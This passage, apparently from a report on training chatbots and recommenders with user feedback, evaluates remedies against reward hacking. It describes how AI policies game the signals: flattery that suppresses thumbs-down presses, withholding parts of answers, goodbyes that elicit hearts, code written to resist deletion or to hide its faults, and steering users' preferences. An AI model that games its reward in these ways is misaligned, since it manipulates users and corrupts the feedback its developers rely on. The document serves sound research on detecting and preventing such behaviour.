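A new policy can also change who gives feedback. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated a survey that 15% of one group of users and 9% of another answered. The two groups were equally satisfied, but satisfaction looked 7 percentage points higher in the group that answered more. The researchers show that a developer can correct for this by recording the traits that explain both satisfaction and willingness to answer. A chatbot developer may not know those traits, in which case a policy that persuaded its happiest users to answer would earn a higher reward without satisfying any more users.

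Kuaishou's test may include a small effect of this kind. A measure that appears to count how often people gave a positive or negative answer rose by about 1.6%, more than the share of satisfied answers did. To find out whether people who ignored the survey differ from those who responded, researchers could pay a random sample of the non-responders to answer it.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

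Another approach starts from a single action whose meaning the developer trusts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) call this action an anchor variable and use it to work out how much other actions reveal about whether users valued something. They tested the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does for a tweet they value.

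In the simplest version, suppose 1% of all users press the button and half of all users value the tweet. All the presses come from the other half, so 2% of users who don't value a tweet press the button. For any other action, such as a click or a reply, the estimate is then:

share who did not value the tweet = share who pressed the button / 0.02

If 2% of the people who don't value a tweet press the button, and no one who values it does, then a 0.8% press rate among people who clicked on the tweet means that 40% of them didn't value it. A 0.1% press rate among people who replied means that 5% of them didn't. This is inverse propensity weighting applied to a sign of disapproval.

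The method depends on three conditions:

- Whether users press the anchor depends on whether they value the tweet, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing the anchor doesn't cause any of the other recorded actions.
- Once a user has pressed the anchor, the actions that made pressing more likely reveal nothing further about value. This holds automatically if nobody presses the button on a tweet they value.

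The developer also has to know which actions lead to others. Twitter users often opened a tweet before deciding to press the button. A model that left this out estimated that a user who clicked had a 32% chance of valuing the tweet, below the 50% assumed for users in general. Including this dependence raised the estimate to 65%. In the example above, if 4% of dissatisfied clickers press the button instead of 2%, the share who didn't value the tweet falls from 40% to 20%.

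Milli and colleagues estimated this link by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that people who valued a tweet behaved the same way in both groups. They warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may draw more clicks for reasons other than value. Such a propensity shift would break the second assumption, so the method can fail on data from the policies it is meant to improve.

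The evidence that it works is limited. The final model ranked actions plausibly, but the researchers didn't compare its estimates with survey answers. It estimated a 93% chance that a user who replied to a tweet valued it, although the same paper points out that people sometimes reply in anger.

A chatbot developer could use the thumbs-down button as an anchor, but a policy could then improve its score by discouraging complaints, for example with flattery. If the share of dissatisfied users who press the button halved and the developer kept using the old share, the estimate of dissatisfaction would halve too.

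### Waiting for later and costlier actions

A developer can also reward actions, such as keeping code in a project, that users take after they have had time to discover problems. The table uses invented figures to compare three such signals. The last column gives how many examples each of good and bad code are needed to tell the two apart at the usual statistical settings.

| Signal | Good code | Bad code | Examples needed |
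|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer accepts it at once | 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| Still in the project after a week | 80% | 40% | about 20 |
| Still in the project after six months | 40% | 15% | about 46 |

After a week, programmers have found many of the faults. After six months, they have also rewritten a lot of good code for unrelated reasons, so the signal is noisier, though in this example it is still better than immediate acceptance. Waiting helps little if most faults stay hidden or if programmers delete most code anyway.

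Delay also makes the data outdated. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and it usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. If it waited a week for feedback, the data would come from a version more than 30 releases old. Jackson and colleagues say their reward is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data, and that older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a habit too much.

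It is also hard to tell which response caused a late outcome. A user may see fifty responses before deciding whether to come back next week, and a price rise or a holiday may affect that decision more than any single response. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

When an action has a downside for the user, such as merging code or sharing an answer with an employer, dissatisfied users are less likely to take it. This widens the gap between how likely approving and dissatisfied users are to act. But such actions are also rarer, which leaves the policy more room to make users more likely to take them. The downside also deters only people who notice it, as the hidden monthly fees in the dark-pattern experiments showed.

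A policy can still exploit these signals. It can write code that people are afraid to delete, put faults where they take months to appear, or avoid risky edits so that a larger share of its edits survive. Cursor fixed two forms of this avoidance by changing what its reward counted.

### Limiting how hard training pushes

Developers commonly penalise a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty is a constant, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the outputs have changed. Under the best policy for this penalty, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

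Suppose again that 98% of a chatbot's responses are in the baseline style, 1% are better answers and 1% are in the copyable style, with rewards of 0.0300, 0.0330 and 0.0399. Training to the optimum gives these shares:

| Penalty | Baseline | Better answers | Copyable style | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (β = 0.005) | 91.5% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 59.9% |
| Medium (β = 0.002) | 40.2% | 1.8% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
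| Weak (β = 0.001) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 57.0% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. No value of β makes the better answers more common than the copyable style.

Reducing the weight on user actions can help more if another part of the reward favours good answers. When the two conflict, the better answer gets the higher reward only if the weight on user actions is low enough. The developer has to find that weight and check it again whenever the reward changes, since adding new reward signals to GPT-4o weakened the one that had been restraining flattery. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited over-optimisation of hearts, but goodbyes increased even at the lower of their two weights. They say that preventing reward hacking completely is still an open problem.

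### A floor on approval

A developer can ignore user actions unless approval reaches a minimum, instead of adding the rewards together. In the table, a policy earns nothing if its approval is below that minimum. The last row shows a new candidate that keeps the copyable format but restores the explanations users missed.

| Policy | Approval | Propensity | No floor | Floor at 60% | Floor at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
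| Baseline | 60% | 5% | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0 |
| Better answers | 66% | 5% | 0.0330 | 0.0330 | 0.0330 |
| Copyable style | 57% | 7% | 0.0399 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyable, with explanations | 61% | 7% | 0.0427 | 0.0427 | 0 |

With only the first three policies available, a floor of 60% gives the better answers the highest reward. If the fourth policy is added, it earns the most instead, because a policy above the floor still gains most by raising propensity. A floor of 65% puts the better answers first again, but the baseline then earns nothing, so training gets no signal from most of what the chatbot currently writes.

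The floor needs an independent measure of approval. If the developer estimates approval by dividing the copy rate by the old propensity, the copyable style appears to have 80% approval and easily clears the floor. A language-model judge can also fail. In one simulation, a therapy chatbot's judge let borderline replies through, and the chatbot learned from them to encourage harm.

Han and colleagues propose counting hearts in the reward for Meta's chatbot only when the helpfulness score is high, but they didn't test this. They expect it to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and to discourage repeated goodbyes. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so helpfulness training did not directly penalise an early goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. The proposal would apply both scores to the same response, which may matter as much as the helpfulness threshold.

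Google has tested a similar rule on a live recommender. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, trained a model on survey answers to predict the chance that a user would be satisfied with an item. They first set the reward to engagement multiplied by that chance. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. They then set the reward to zero whenever the chance was below 75%, which worked better.

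Suppose people watch one video for ten minutes and half of them are satisfied, and they watch another for five minutes and 90% are satisfied. Multiplying watch time by the satisfaction rate gives rewards of 5.0 and 4.5, so the less satisfying video scores higher. With the satisfaction floor, that video gets no reward.

Over more than a month, the version with the floor increased satisfying engagement by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. Those figures relied on a separate model's predictions of satisfaction, but actual survey answers moved the same way, with five-star ratings up 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings down 1.89%. Dislikes, which the satisfaction model had not trained on, fell by 1.11%. However, that model used time spent on an item, so a policy that learned to hold people's attention could also have raised its predictions.

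A zero discourages a bad output only if it is the lowest possible score. If honest failures score below zero, as Composer's did, an output that falls below the floor has to score no higher than they do.

Companies can also set a minimum standard when choosing which version to release. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. The teaser endings still reached users the following year. A release check catches only the problems it tests for, and later changes to the system prompt may never go through it.

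### Rewarding only the effect on approval

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to reward a policy for some of its effects and not for others. Applied to copying, the developer would calculate the reward as if propensity had stayed at its level for a default answer:

path-specific reward = new approval × default propensity

With the baseline as the default, the better answers earn 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.0330 and the baseline earns 0.0300. The copyable style earns 0.57 × 0.05 = 0.0285, so it falls from first place to last.

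To calculate this, the developer must already know that approval is 57%. A survey could supply the figure, but then the developer could reward approval directly. If the formula were applied to follow-up messages and dissatisfied users sent more of them, the effect through approval would favour worse answers.

The method is more useful when a policy changes users over time. Farquhar and colleagues call something a "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They simulated a recommender whose users came to like whatever it showed them, and scored the recommender as if the users' preferences had stayed fixed or had developed under a default policy. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, while accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer.

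Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused it. The method removes the incentive to change users but doesn't prevent changes that happen as a side effect, so it is safe only if these are usually harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

In a simulation, researchers can calculate what users' preferences would have been under another policy. With real users, experiments alone cannot identify effects that develop over several steps, so the developer needs further assumptions. Someone must also decide which changes in users should count toward the policy's reward. In the simulation, the researchers let the policy build loyalty, on the grounds that good service earns it. But on a companion app, a user who returns every night may be loyal or dependent.

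### Making the action equally easy

Product design can remove some differences in propensity. For example, a single button could copy any reply in full, so that a paragraph takes no more effort to copy than a list. The developer could also prevent the policy from adding its own share links or buttons.

Making the user's action equally easy for every response solves only a small part of the problem. Users of Meta's chatbot could leave a heart in the same way on any message, yet goodbyes still drew more hearts. Accepting a suggestion in Cursor takes one key whatever its length, but short fragments are still easier to accept because they are quicker to check. Making actions equally easy can also mean removing something useful, such as a separate button for copying only the code.

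### Which remedies block which routes

No one appears to have published a test of a language model trained with randomly timed approval surveys, an anchor variable or a path-specific objective. The table is therefore based partly on how each remedy works, and it assumes that the developer measures approval well wherever a remedy depends on that measurement.

| Remedy | More copyable style | Goodbyes and requests to react | Withholding part of an answer | Avoiding a bad score | Misleading users |
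|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval survey in the reward | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, if it covers questions and failures too | Blocks only if users answer after learning the truth |
| Anchor variable | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Later or costlier action | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly, if the error appears in time |
| Smaller weight or drift penalty | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
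| Floor on approval | Blocks below the floor | Blocks below the floor | Blocks below the floor | Only if missing the floor gets the worst score | No |
| Path-specific objective | Blocks | Blocks | Not if dissatisfied users reply more | No | No |
| Equally easy actions | Partly | No | No | No | No |
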